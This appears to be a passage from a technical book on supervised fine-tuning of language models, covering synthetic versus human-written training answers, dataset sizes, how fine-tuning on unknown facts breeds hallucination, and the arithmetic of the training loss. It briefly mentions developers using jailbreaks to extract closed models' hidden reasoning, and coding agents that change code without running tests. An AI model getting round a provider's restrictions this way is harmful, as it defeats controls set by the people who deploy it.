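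Tülu 3, an open recipe from November 2024, consists of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. Its SFT data includes model-written sets for particular skills, such as math and code. Lambert puts the full SFT dataset at about a million examples and 500 million tokens, compared with 52,000 examples and 10 million tokens for Stanford's Alpaca in 2023. If people wrote a million answers at ten minutes each and $50 an hour, the wages alone would be about $8.3 million. The average Tülu 3 example has about 500 tokens, and few people could write that much well in ten minutes.

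### DeepSeek-R1 and its cold start

The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without demonstrations. The company's researchers explain in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that they suspected human ways of reasoning might keep a model from finding better ones. They used reinforcement learning instead, rewarding the model for correct final answers in the required format. During this training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

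A strong base model can therefore learn to solve some checkable problems without any demonstrations. However, the team left mathematical proofs out of its reinforcement learning data because it is hard to check whether a proof is correct. R1-Zero was also weak at writing and open-ended questions, and its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

For DeepSeek-R1, the team therefore added a small round of SFT before reinforcement learning. It called the data for this round a "cold start" and made it in five steps:

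1. R1-Zero attempted thousands of reasoning problems several times each.
2. Filters kept the attempts that had a correct final answer and a readable format.
3. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style.
4. A language model rewrote more of it, with the annotators' versions as examples.
5. People checked the results.

The mathematics came from R1-Zero and the style from the annotators. DeepSeek says it wanted this style mainly to make a better product, since users find first-person reasoning more engaging. R1 often uses "I" where R1-Zero used "we" or no pronoun. The researchers acknowledge that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

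Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), puts the cold-start dataset at more than 100,000 samples, while DeepSeek refers to thousands. DeepSeek made the data, so its figure is probably more accurate.

After reinforcement learning, DeepSeek sampled new solutions from the improved model, kept only the correct ones and collected about 600,000 reasoning examples. It removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 200,000 more examples covered tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation, and came partly from the SFT data for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. For some of these, a model generated the reasoning and annotators checked the output.

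The examples in the combined set have an average length of 5,355 tokens, whereas a typical InstructGPT answer ran to a sentence or two.

The team then fine-tuned on the combined set and ran a second stage of reinforcement learning. Besides preparing the model for that stage, this larger round of SFT preserved solutions that the first stage of reinforcement learning had made possible.

### Olmo 3 and the recipes of 2026

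SFT teaches the base model of Olmo 3, an open model, to write out its reasoning before it answers. DPO and reinforcement learning follow. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the SFT step as especially effective for smaller models.

Xiaomi fine-tuned MiMo-V2-Flash on millions of examples. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) states that the company's own specialized models generated the answers. Xiaomi's researchers see SFT as a way to activate abilities that the base model already has and to teach it the desired format and style. They then trained several specialist teachers, most of them with reinforcement learning, and used them to train the final model. But the strongest teacher on BrowseComp, a test of web research, had only gone through SFT.

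Zhipu AI's description of supervised fine-tuning in *GLM-5* (2026) is less complete and leaves out who wrote the answers for ordinary chat. For logic problems, the team used rejection sampling. For math and science, it kept only problems that were difficult for its previous model, GLM-4.7. Recordings of coding work often contain mistakes followed by corrections. The team left the mistakes in the text but excluded them from the loss, so the model could learn to correct errors without learning to make them.

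GLM-5 does use answers from human experts, but at a later stage, during general reinforcement learning. The team included them as examples of good style because training only on model-written text had led to verbose and formulaic answers. The description includes no measurement of how much the human answers helped.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek fine-tunes a separate specialist model for each domain and then trains it with reinforcement learning. The final model then learns from more than ten specialists through on-policy distillation, using the probabilities they assign to its own attempts. The description of these stages doesn't identify who wrote the fine-tuning data.

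Some developers combine specialists differently. According to Lambert and Timbers, Microsoft trained three specialists for MAI-Thinking-1 with reinforcement learning, combined their abilities in one model through SFT on their written reasoning, and then trained that model with more reinforcement learning.

Nvidia provides the most detailed list of authors in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). SFT is the first stage after pretraining, and most of the answers come from other developers' models:

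| Task | Models that wrote the answers | Selection or amount |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | GLM-5 | A reward model chose the best of several answers |
| Math, apart from proofs | DeepSeek-V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale | 3.7 million examples |
| Competitive programming | GPT-OSS-120B | Rejection sampling |
| Code for graphics processors | DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B | The code had to compile and give correct results, and Nvidia kept the fastest version |
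| Repairing software | MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-Coder-480B | Rules removed bad working habits, such as changing code without running tests |
| Work in a computer terminal | DeepSeek-V3.2 | About 370,000 conversations |

The filter for software repairs is necessary because a model can complete a task in a way that nobody should imitate. It might leave debugging commands in the finished code or spend most of its time reading files. Checking only the final result would let these examples through.

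People had smaller roles in this dataset. They devised strategies for a simulated user, such as challenging an assumption or asking for clarification, so that the chats would vary. They also inspected some of the best- and worst-scoring translations. Data suppliers helped Nvidia put together search tasks that require 50 to 100 queries, and MiniMax 2.5 and GLM 5.1 carried out the tasks.

### How far the shift has gone

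Lambert concludes that synthetic answers have "largely won" in SFT because stronger models now write better answers than most people can provide at scale. He makes an exception for some of the hardest reasoning problems.

MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron 3 Ultra clearly support his main claim. DeepSeek-R1 supports it too, although annotators helped with editing and checking. GLM-5 supports it for reasoning and code but is unclear about chat, and DeepSeek-V4 provides little evidence either way.

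For Nemotron's most demanding searches, people helped with the tasks, but models produced the answers. Zhipu developed math and science questions with annotation companies, but used them for reinforcement learning. It also kept only questions that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, could solve. In these projects, people supplied difficult questions more often than difficult answers. When they wrote or rewrote answers, it was mainly for style.

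However, these projects may not be typical of the companies with the strongest models. Nvidia could use answers from several other developers' models, but a company with the best model for a task has no better model to copy. Some of these companies have been clients of Mercor, which is part of an industry that sells ideal answers written by experts. But developers can also use experts' answers as references for grading a model's attempts, so these purchases don't prove that the answers are used for SFT.

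### What copying a stronger model can teach

A model trained on another model's answers may learn to sound like it without becoming as capable. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned several open models to imitate ChatGPT. Imitation improved the models' style and made them better at following instructions. It did much less for factual accuracy, coding and problem solving, and the crowd workers who judged the answers had trouble noticing this.

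The researchers concluded that a better base model was an important competitive advantage, but that a rival with an equally good one could easily copy a chatbot's manner without paying for expensive annotations. Distillation is therefore a good way to save money when teaching a model tone and format. Developers should also test a distilled model on tasks with known answers, because a confident tone can easily mislead a human judge.

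Later, the DeepSeek team fine-tuned several smaller models on R1's reasoning and reported that they reasoned better than the original instruction-tuned versions. The Olmo 3 team's experience with smaller models was similar. These are the developers' own assessments, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that imitation transfers only style.

One likely reason is that the training examples changed. A short chatbot answer shows the student model a result, whereas a reasoning example may include thousands of tokens of intermediate work. DeepSeek's math examples average about 6,100 tokens, and the team removed those with wrong answers. The datasets also grew. OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 set of reasoning examples, contains about 10 billion tokens, roughly a thousand times as many as Alpaca. Base models also improved between 2023 and 2025, so it isn't clear how much of the progress came from better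 examples.

Longer reasoning also made distillation harder to arrange. Lambert notes that closed services stopped returning their models' full reasoning, so developers turned to open models, whose reasoning they can record in full. Some tried to extract the closed models' hidden reasoning with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Licenses can limit the use of even public datasets. Nvidia started with more than 97,000 examples from one collection of research tasks and kept about 21,700 after removing those it wasn't cleared to use commercially.

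Critics of synthetic data often mention model collapse, in which rare facts and styles disappear while small errors grow. Lambert thinks this is mainly a problem with unfiltered, repetitive text from a single model. Developers can largely avoid it by using several teacher models, mixing in human writing, and removing duplicates and poor answers. Nvidia does most of this, but using several teachers helps less if they have all learned the same mistake.

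### What people can still add

The best reason to pay for human answers is that no available model can do the task. Rejection sampling then has no successful answers to keep, and distillation has no capable teacher. Even then, a person may only need to correct the model's first wrong step for it to finish the task.

People can also write answers without inheriting a teacher model's errors. Nemotron 3 Ultra learned to chat from GLM-5, and Zhipu hasn't disclosed who wrote GLM-5's chat answers, so nobody outside the company can trace the origins of Nemotron's behavior. A second model may miss mistakes it shares with the teacher, and models that judge answers tend to favor their own. Student models can even acquire a teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits. Human answers are independent of the teacher only if the annotators haven't secretly used the same chatbots.

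Taste is another reason to use human-written answers, although the evidence is weaker. Zhipu's team evidently thought expert writing was worth buying even when models could produce any amount of text. Their experience suggests that a few well-written answers may be useful as a standard for style, and that a developer may not need to replace all its model-written data to benefit from them.

People also have to decide which values a model should follow, but they can express them in rules instead of answers. For its safety data, Nvidia assigned a response policy to each prompt and had a model generate an answer that followed it. This is cheap and consistent, but someone has to anticipate the problem. The rule "Don't call a deduction from a deposit illegal unless you know the local law" is easy to write after reading a bad email to a landlord, but hard to think of beforehand. Writing some answers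 by hand is a good way to discover missing rules.

A developer can pay people to answer only the problems that models fail to solve. Suppose it has 10,000 checkable problems and its own model solves 7,000. If a stronger model solves half of the rest, 1,500 remain for annotators. At one hour per problem and $105 an hour, those would cost $157,500, compared with $1.05 million for all 10,000. The real saving would probably be smaller, because problems that neither model can solve are likely to take an expert longer than an hour.

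## How many answers are needed and what they teach

A developer that pays annotators only for the problems models can't solve still has to decide how many answers to collect. Advice and practice range from 50 to more than a million. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide to a service the company is now winding down, recommends that customers start with 50 well-made demonstrations. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned a base model into a competitive assistant with 1,000. OpenAI had used about 13,000 for InstructGPT, and Meta stopped collecting at 27,540 for Llama 2.

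| Project | Demonstrations | What they mainly had to teach |
|---|---|---|
| A customer of OpenAI's service | 50 to start with | One task, style or format |
| LIMA | 1,000 | The general manner of an assistant |
| InstructGPT | About 13,000 | The same, before training on rankings |
| Llama 2 | 27,540 | The same, before training on ratings |
| Tülu 3 | About a million | Manner, plus skills such as math and code |
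| OpenThoughts 3 | More than a million | Long reasoning |

OpenAI's customers fine-tune a model that already behaves as an assistant. They may only want it to sort complaints into five categories, which a few dozen examples can teach. OpenAI accepts as few as 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. If 50 good examples have no effect, it advises rethinking the task or the prompt before adding more.

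LIMA, InstructGPT and Llama 2 started from base models, which had to learn how to respond to many kinds of requests. Developers also use the largest datasets to improve math, coding and reasoning, which seem to benefit from practice on many different problems.

Answer length also varies greatly between datasets. LIMA's training data comes to about 750,000 tokens. OpenThoughts 3 has about 10 billion, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. OpenThoughts 3 has roughly a thousand times as many examples as LIMA, but roughly 13,000 times as much text.

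### LIMA's thousand answers

Zhou and colleagues wanted to know how little fine-tuning a good base model needs. They took 600 examples from Stack Exchange and wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit community for short fiction. They wrote another 200 prompts with answers themselves and added 50 examples from an existing collection of language tasks.

The prompts were varied, but the answers all had to sound like a helpful assistant. For example, the researchers kept a Stack Exchange answer only if it had a score of at least 10, was neither very short nor very long, and avoided the first person. In the answers they wrote themselves, they often acknowledged the question before answering it.

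The team fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMa on these examples, without reinforcement learning. Crowd workers then compared its answers to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants available in April 2023. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46% and Bard's in 58%. LIMA also generally did better than a model of the same size that the team fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 model-written answers.

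These percentages count ties in LIMA's favor, so the workers preferred GPT-4 57% of the time. The test may also have suited LIMA, because members of the research team wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts. They weren't the same members who wrote the training prompts, but the two groups had been in contact and shared some ideas about what to ask.

In experiments with a smaller model, better answers and more varied prompts both helped. Filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a scale from 1 to 6. Using up to 16 times as many answers made no clear difference. But ChatGPT did the grading, so this result mostly concerns qualities that another chatbot detects in an answer.

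Adding just 30 well-chosen conversations to LIMA's training data raised its share of excellent replies in conversation from 45.2% to 76.1%. The 13 examples of declining a harmful request were evidently not enough, though. LIMA replied safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but it recommended a drug to a user who wanted to drug a neighbor's barking dog.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

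### Style or skill

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared a chat version of Llama 2 with its base model to see how training had changed its answers. The chat model answered 1,000 requests, and the researchers checked how the base model ranked each token of those answers, given the same text up to that point. The token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed were mostly words such as "However", "Here" and "cannot", while factual details usually stayed the same.

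They then tried to produce an assistant without any further training, by giving base models a fixed prompt with a general instruction and as few as three examples in an assistant's style. With this prompt, strong base models matched or surpassed their fine-tuned versions on a varied set of 1,000 instructions.

The token comparison is less conclusive than it looks. The base model was always continuing text that the chat model had begun, which helped it continue as the chat model would. A few different tokens can also change an answer greatly. An answer that opens with "I cannot" will continue quite differently from one that opens with "Here", and a single wrong digit ruins a calculation.

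In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples, from 100 up to 10,000 where they had that many. The tasks had right and wrong answers, and included math, coding and multi-step questions. In the math and multi-step tasks, the models had mostly learned the required format after 100 examples, but their reasoning kept improving with more.

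Accuracy followed a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where P is accuracy, D is the number of examples and b is a constant for each model and task. Each doubling of the data therefore multiplies accuracy by the same factor. Suppose that going from 500 to 1,000 answers raises accuracy from 40% to 44%. The next 1,000 answers should raise it to 48.4%, and 2,000 more should raise it to about 53%. At $50 an answer, those two steps would cost $50,000 and $100,000. The pattern must end at some point because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but a developer can use it to decide roughly when to stop collecting answers.

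The researchers also compared LIMA's 1,000 examples with 1,000 examples of grade-school math. Llama 3 8B solved 14.7% of the test problems in math after training on LIMA's data and 46.5% after training on the math examples. But when GPT-4o judged pairs of answers to these problems, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's answer 84.4% of the time and the math-trained model's answer 0.24% of the time. This result weakens the case for the hypothesis, because much of LIMA's evidence came from judges' preferences.

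Raghavendra and colleagues did this work at Scale AI, which would benefit if developers thought they needed more training data. But the math scores don't depend on subjective judgment, and the developers who now train on millions of examples have evidently reached a similar conclusion.

The results still don't show that fine-tuning creates an ability from nothing. A base model may have learned plenty of arithmetic from the web and only need practice to use it reliably. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to separate the two effects by extracting the superficial part of what a fine-tuned model had learned and adding it to the base model. This made the base model safe and inoffensive, but it still did worse than the fine-tuned model on grade-school math and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

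Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the debate has suffered from vague terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". They propose measuring how much information someone has to add to a model before it reaches a given score:

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program P that scores at least δ on task T when it can use the model's parameters θ

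The program can contain compressed training examples, a small set of changes to the parameters, or a prompt. LIMA's thousand answers and the three examples in Lin and colleagues' prompt can therefore be measured on the same scale. Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, but any program that works gives an upper limit on its length.

For some of the tasks the researchers tried, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. A model with 7 billion parameters typically takes up about 14 gigabytes, nearly 100,000 times as much. Getting the best performance out of a model that had only been pretrained often took programs of megabytes or even gigabytes, but after the model was trained further, much shorter programs gave the same performance.

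On this view, superficiality is a matter of degree, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately set no cutoff. Their results help explain how LIMA could do so well with 1,000 answers while math scores kept rising with thousands more. A small amount of data can improve a model a lot, but the last improvements take much more. A team that wants a pleasant general assistant can probably stop at a few thousand varied, carefully written answers. A team working on math or code should keep adding examples as long as test scores rise enough to justify the cost, or consider reinforcement learning.

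### How a true answer can teach invention

Ideal answers can also teach a model to make up facts. Suppose a user asks where the town of Benedict is, and the annotator looks it up and writes that it is in Hubbard County, Minnesota. The answer is true and helpful, but if the base model never learned this fact, it has no basis for giving that answer. Training on it still makes the model more likely to name a specific county. When someone asks about another obscure town, the model may name a county that merely sounds plausible.

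Conversely, training can teach a model to withhold an answer it knows. This happens if an annotator doesn't know the capital of Toledo District, in Belize, and writes "I'm not sure," but the model knows that it is Punta Gorda.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 talk. Other researchers had similar concerns, including Leo Gao in his 2021 post *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. The ideal answer depends partly on what the model has learned, which the annotator can't see, so an answer that suits one model may be a bad example for another. Distillation carries the same risk, since a stronger teacher model's answers will often include facts that the student model hasn't learned.

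### Training on facts a model doesn't know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with short factual questions based on Wikidata. ("Hallucination" is the usual term for a plausible but false statement by a model.) They first had to find out what their base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, already knew. They asked it each question with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples. For every prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

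| Category | When the base model answers correctly | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Its most probable answer is right with every prompt | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Its most probable answer is right with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only some random samples are right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
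| Unknown | Never | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

Next, the researchers fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned these facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training as accuracy on separate questions peaked, the unknown facts had done almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them.

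Accuracy fell with longer training, however. A model trained only on unknown facts correctly answered 95.6% of new questions from the highly known category at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes over the data. By then it was getting many questions wrong that the base model had answered correctly every time.

A simple equation described the results fairly well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned)

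Accuracy is in percent, and the two quantities in parentheses are shares of the whole dataset. If half the dataset is unknown facts, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points. In the experiment with such a dataset, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after long training.

Training the model on unknown facts of one kind, such as the locations of places, could also make it worse at other kinds of question, such as who founded an organization. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learns a general habit of giving answers it has no basis for. But they studied only one model and only short answers.

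In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied how models respond to unfamiliar questions. They argue that a model learns the connection between an unfamiliar question and its answer poorly, but can still reduce the loss by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like, so it makes the same sort of blind guess when a user asks something unfamiliar.

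Researchers fine-tuned two versions of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. For the first, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly across A, B, C and D. For the second, the answers supplied for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread across all four letters, while the second model's approached an even split between B and C.

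The researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know". The model learned to say this more often as questions became less familiar, and it still answered most familiar questions correctly. When they put the same number of "I don't know" answers on randomly chosen questions, the model used the phrase regardless of familiarity. Admissions of ignorance therefore have to go with unfamiliar questions, and a general instruction to annotators to be modest could easily have the same effect as placing them at random.

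### Habit or interference

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They trained on 8,000 facts the model already knew and 8,000 it did not. Accuracy on other facts the model had known before training rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown ones. Accuracy stayed high when they left out the unknown facts.

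But they found a different explanation for the loss. They invented up to a million places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names like "Bergadena", made from parts of Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model's accuracy on real places dropped by 39 points after it learned a million facts about places with realistic names, but by at most 4 points when the places had codes.

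If the model were only learning to answer without knowledge, the codes should have done about as much harm as the invented names. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names. For instance, learning that Bergadena is in Greece can make the model more likely to place Milan there too. In another test, with 10,000 facts, the researchers made the invented names gradually less realistic, and the loss shrank from 10.3 points to 7.2, then 3.8, then 2.1 with pure codes.

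*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related finding by Sun and colleagues that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

This doesn't refute Schulman's argument. Kaplan and colleagues measured how often models lost facts they had learned earlier, whereas Schulman was mostly concerned with questions that a model could never answer. For those questions, Kang and colleagues give good evidence that models copy the kind of answer they were trained on. Both effects are probably real. Unfortunately, the new facts that annotators write are usually about people and places with ordinary names, where interference is worst.

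Kaplan and colleagues greatly reduced the loss of accuracy by first training the model on known facts and saving a copy of it. For the rest of training, they penalized the model when its probabilities moved too far from the copy's. The model still learned nearly all the new facts, and its accuracy on the old ones fell by only about 2 points.

They also fine-tuned a model on 15,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, where facts appear only in passing. Accuracy on held-out facts fell 7.4 points from its peak, but ended only 2.6 points below where it started. The problem therefore looks much smaller with typical assistant data than with a dataset full of obscure facts.

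### Errors from pretraining and from tests

Models would make things up even if annotators never wrote an unfamiliar fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) show mathematically that pretraining leads to errors even when every sentence in the training text is true. One of their examples is a person's birthday, which a model can't work out from any general pattern. When they asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, none gave the right title or year.

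They also blame the way developers score tests. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can only help. A developer that chooses the model with the best score will tend to choose one that guesses.

Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to show that scoring affects whether a model guesses or declines to answer. The model received 2 points for a correct answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. If p is the probability that a guess is right, guessing earns 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 points on average. When the model also lost 3 points for "I don't know", guessing was never worse, and the model increasingly guessed as questions became unfamiliar. When "I don't know" scored 0, guessing scored better on average only if p was above 60%, and the model increasingly declined to answer instead.

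Careful demonstrations can't solve all of this, but they can at least avoid making it worse, and they can give a model examples of answering "I don't know."

### Repairing the answer about Benedict

Before training on the answer about Benedict, a developer could check whether the model already knows it. The method of Gekhman and colleagues needs 170 short answers from the base model and a reliable reference answer, which the annotator has already found. In their data, the model's answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never Hubbard County, so the model almost certainly doesn't know where Benedict is.

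The developer could simply delete the example. In the experiments, deleting unknown facts prevented most of the harm from long training without reducing accuracy. But a deleted example can't teach the model how to respond when it doesn't know. An annotator could write this instead:

> I don't know where Benedict is. If you know the state, a map search should find it quickly.

The answer shouldn't add the true detail that Benedict is "a small town in the Midwest" unless the model has also learned it.

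The annotator should give "Punta Gorda" as the capital of Toledo District, because the base model gets it right with some prompts. If the first draft said "I'm not sure", a reviewer should replace it. Questions like this are particularly useful. A model trained only on such maybe-known facts got 43.6% of all test questions right, compared with 40.5% for one trained only on highly known facts. This suggests that fine-tuning teaches more than style, since the choice of facts affects how well a model uses what it already knows.

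Scott McGrew's job is a harder case. The base model occasionally answered "journalist", but it also answered "musician" and "film director". Training for a long time on many facts like this reduced accuracy, so it is probably best to leave the question out of the training data.

Admitting ignorance has a price. Gekhman and colleagues took a dataset in which half the facts were unknown and replaced those answers with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As shares of all the questions, the results at the early stopping point were:

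| Answers to unknown facts in training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

The model gave far fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones, which is a good tradeoff for medical questions but perhaps not for trivia.

If users need to know about Benedict, the developer can put the fact in the prompt, for example by having the system search for it first. Raghavendra and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning, using 100 news events from after the model's pretraining. Some questions asked about an event directly, such as which artist had the most-streamed song on Spotify in 2023. Others required a further step, such as naming that artist's father. A model that had already practiced this kind of reasoning answered 55% of the two-step questions correctly after fine-tuning on the events, and 71%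 with the event in the prompt. Annotators can write answers that rely on a supplied text, so that the model learns to use one.

The developer has to repeat the probes for each new base model, because it will know different facts, and perhaps rewrite some answers. Long answers are also harder to check. At 170 model outputs per fact, a biography with 20 facts would require 3,400 outputs. The idea is practical enough that Meta tried to match Llama 3's fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining, as Gekhman and colleagues note.

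An annotator writing a long answer can often leave out the details that the model doesn't know. In an example from Kang and colleagues, a model trained on answers without such details wrote shorter responses and made fewer mistakes.

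## Adjusting the parameters to match the answers

Once a developer has settled on its answers, a program uses them to adjust the model's parameters by repeating the same few operations thousands of times. For a very short answer, a reader can follow these operations by hand. Suppose the prompt is "Where is Benedict located?" and the annotator has written "I don't know" because the base model never learned where Benedict is.

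### From text to tokens

A base model reads one continuous text, so the program has to mark where the question ends and the answer begins. It uses a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens around each message. These tokens mark the start and end of the user's message, then the start and end of the assistant's answer. Many templates also have space at the start for a system message, where the developer can put general instructions or the current date. An example system message in the RLHF Book tells the model to answer in the style of a pirate.

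The markers work because they appear in the same places in every demonstration. When a user asks a question, the program puts it in the same template, ending with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. When the model produces the end marker, the program stops generating text. Templates differ between families of models, so developers have to keep using the one they trained with.

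The program then splits the text into tokens and builds a mask that records which tokens count in the loss. The mask excludes the question and the markers around it, but keeps the answer and its end marker. If the answer is "I don't know" and "don't" is a single token, four tokens count: the three words and the end marker.

### Measuring the loss

Next, the program runs the model on the whole text, a step known as the forward pass. At each position, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

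p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The model predicts each token from the annotator's earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else. Since the program already has the full answer, it can compute all the predictions at once instead of having the model write one token at a time. A drawback, according to *The Craft of Post-Training* (No Starch Press, 2026), is that the model gets no training in recovering from its own mistakes.

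The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the annotator's tokens:

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ_t log p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for the prompt, y_t for token number t of the answer, y_<t for the answer's earlier tokens, and T for the number of tokens that count. The logarithm is the natural one. With invented probabilities, the calculation for "I don't know" looks like this:

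| Token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| don't | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| know | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| End marker | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| Mean | | 1.21 |

The end marker has the highest loss because this base model would probably have kept writing.

A loss is easier to interpret as a probability. Here, e^(−1.21) gives 0.30, the geometric mean of the four probabilities. This is less than their ordinary average of 0.40 because one very unlikely token lowers the geometric mean a lot. If the loss falls from 2.3 to 1.8, the typical probability of the annotator's next token has risen from about 10% to 16.5%.

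### One update by hand

Suppose the vocabulary contains only three tokens, and the text so far is "I don't know". The logits for the next token are 2 for "but", 1 for "exactly" and 0 for the end marker. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The annotator stopped here, so the end marker is the target.

The program needs the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change with a small increase in each logit. The loss for a target y is −log p_y, or −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j). Its derivative with respect to each logit is simply the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the target:

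∂L/∂z_i = p_i − 1 if i is the target, and p_i otherwise

The gradient is therefore (0.665, 0.245, −0.910). To reduce the loss, the program moves each logit in the opposite direction. With a step of size 1, it subtracts the whole gradient:

| Token | Old logit | Gradient | New logit | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| but | 2 | 0.665 | 1.335 | 0.665 | 0.452 |
| exactly | 1 | 0.245 | 0.755 | 0.245 | 0.253 |
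| End marker | 0 | −0.910 | 0.910 | 0.090 | 0.295 |

The end marker is now more than three times as probable, and the loss has fallen from 2.41 to 1.22. The probability of "exactly" has risen slightly even though its logit fell, because the logit of "but" fell much more.

In the formula, the push on the target's logit is 1 − p, so the model learns most from tokens it gave a low probability. A token with a probability of 0.1 gets a push of 0.9, while one with a probability of 0.8 gets only 0.2. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that an unlikely token may be exactly what the model needs to learn, but it may also be a typo or just one of several good ways to say the same thing.

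In a real model, the program can't change the logits directly, because the model computes them from billions of parameters. It therefore works backward through the model's calculations to find how each parameter affects the loss, which is called backpropagation. The simplest update multiplies the gradient by a small number η, the learning rate, and subtracts the result:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Most developers use a refinement called AdamW. It scales down the steps for parameters with large past gradients and scales up the steps for those with small ones, so each parameter typically moves by roughly the learning rate at each update, about 0.00001 in a common setup. AdamW also shrinks the parameters slightly toward zero, which tends to help the model on new text.

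All of the model's answers depend on the same parameters, so an update that makes it stop after "I don't know" could also make it stop there when a user asks about wine and more information would be useful. Thousands of other demonstrations change the same parameters in different directions, and the trained model is a compromise between them.

### Choosing which tokens count

Most developers mask the prompt because the user will supply it anyway. Masking matters most when prompts are long. In OpenAI's data, a typical chat prompt was about six times as long as a typical answer to a customer. Without a mask, most of the loss on such an example would come from predicting what customers type. Training on prompts could help a developer who has few answers and an unusual subject, because the prompts contain real text about that subject. But the developer can instead teach the model the subject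 in a separate round of training on documents, and then mask the prompts as usual.

When a conversation has several turns, the program can train on all of the assistant's replies or only on the last one. Using all of them gets more training out of each conversation, but it only makes sense if the earlier replies are good too. If a weaker model wrote the earlier replies and an annotator wrote the last one, the mask should cover the weaker model's replies.

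The developer also has to decide whether to weight tokens or answers equally. Suppose one answer has 10 tokens with an average loss of 2, and another has 90 tokens with an average loss of 1. The average over all tokens is 1.1, because the short answer has only a tenth of the tokens. If the program averages within each answer first, both answers count equally and the loss is 1.5. *The Craft of Post-Training* recommends averaging over tokens in most cases, but this can give short answers very little influence in a mixed dataset. In DeepSeek-R1's data, a reasoning example of average length has as many tokens as about 1,300 copies of "I don't know", each with its end marker.

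Answers of different lengths also waste computation. A program that processes several examples together has to fill the shorter ones with meaningless padding tokens until all are equally long. Packing avoids this by joining short examples into one long row. If half of the space in eight rows is padding, the same eight examples fit into about four rows. But the program must then keep the model from using the previous example in the row as context. Otherwise, the model might learn to use details from an unrelated recipe to answer a question about Benedict.

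### Batch size, learning rate and number of passes

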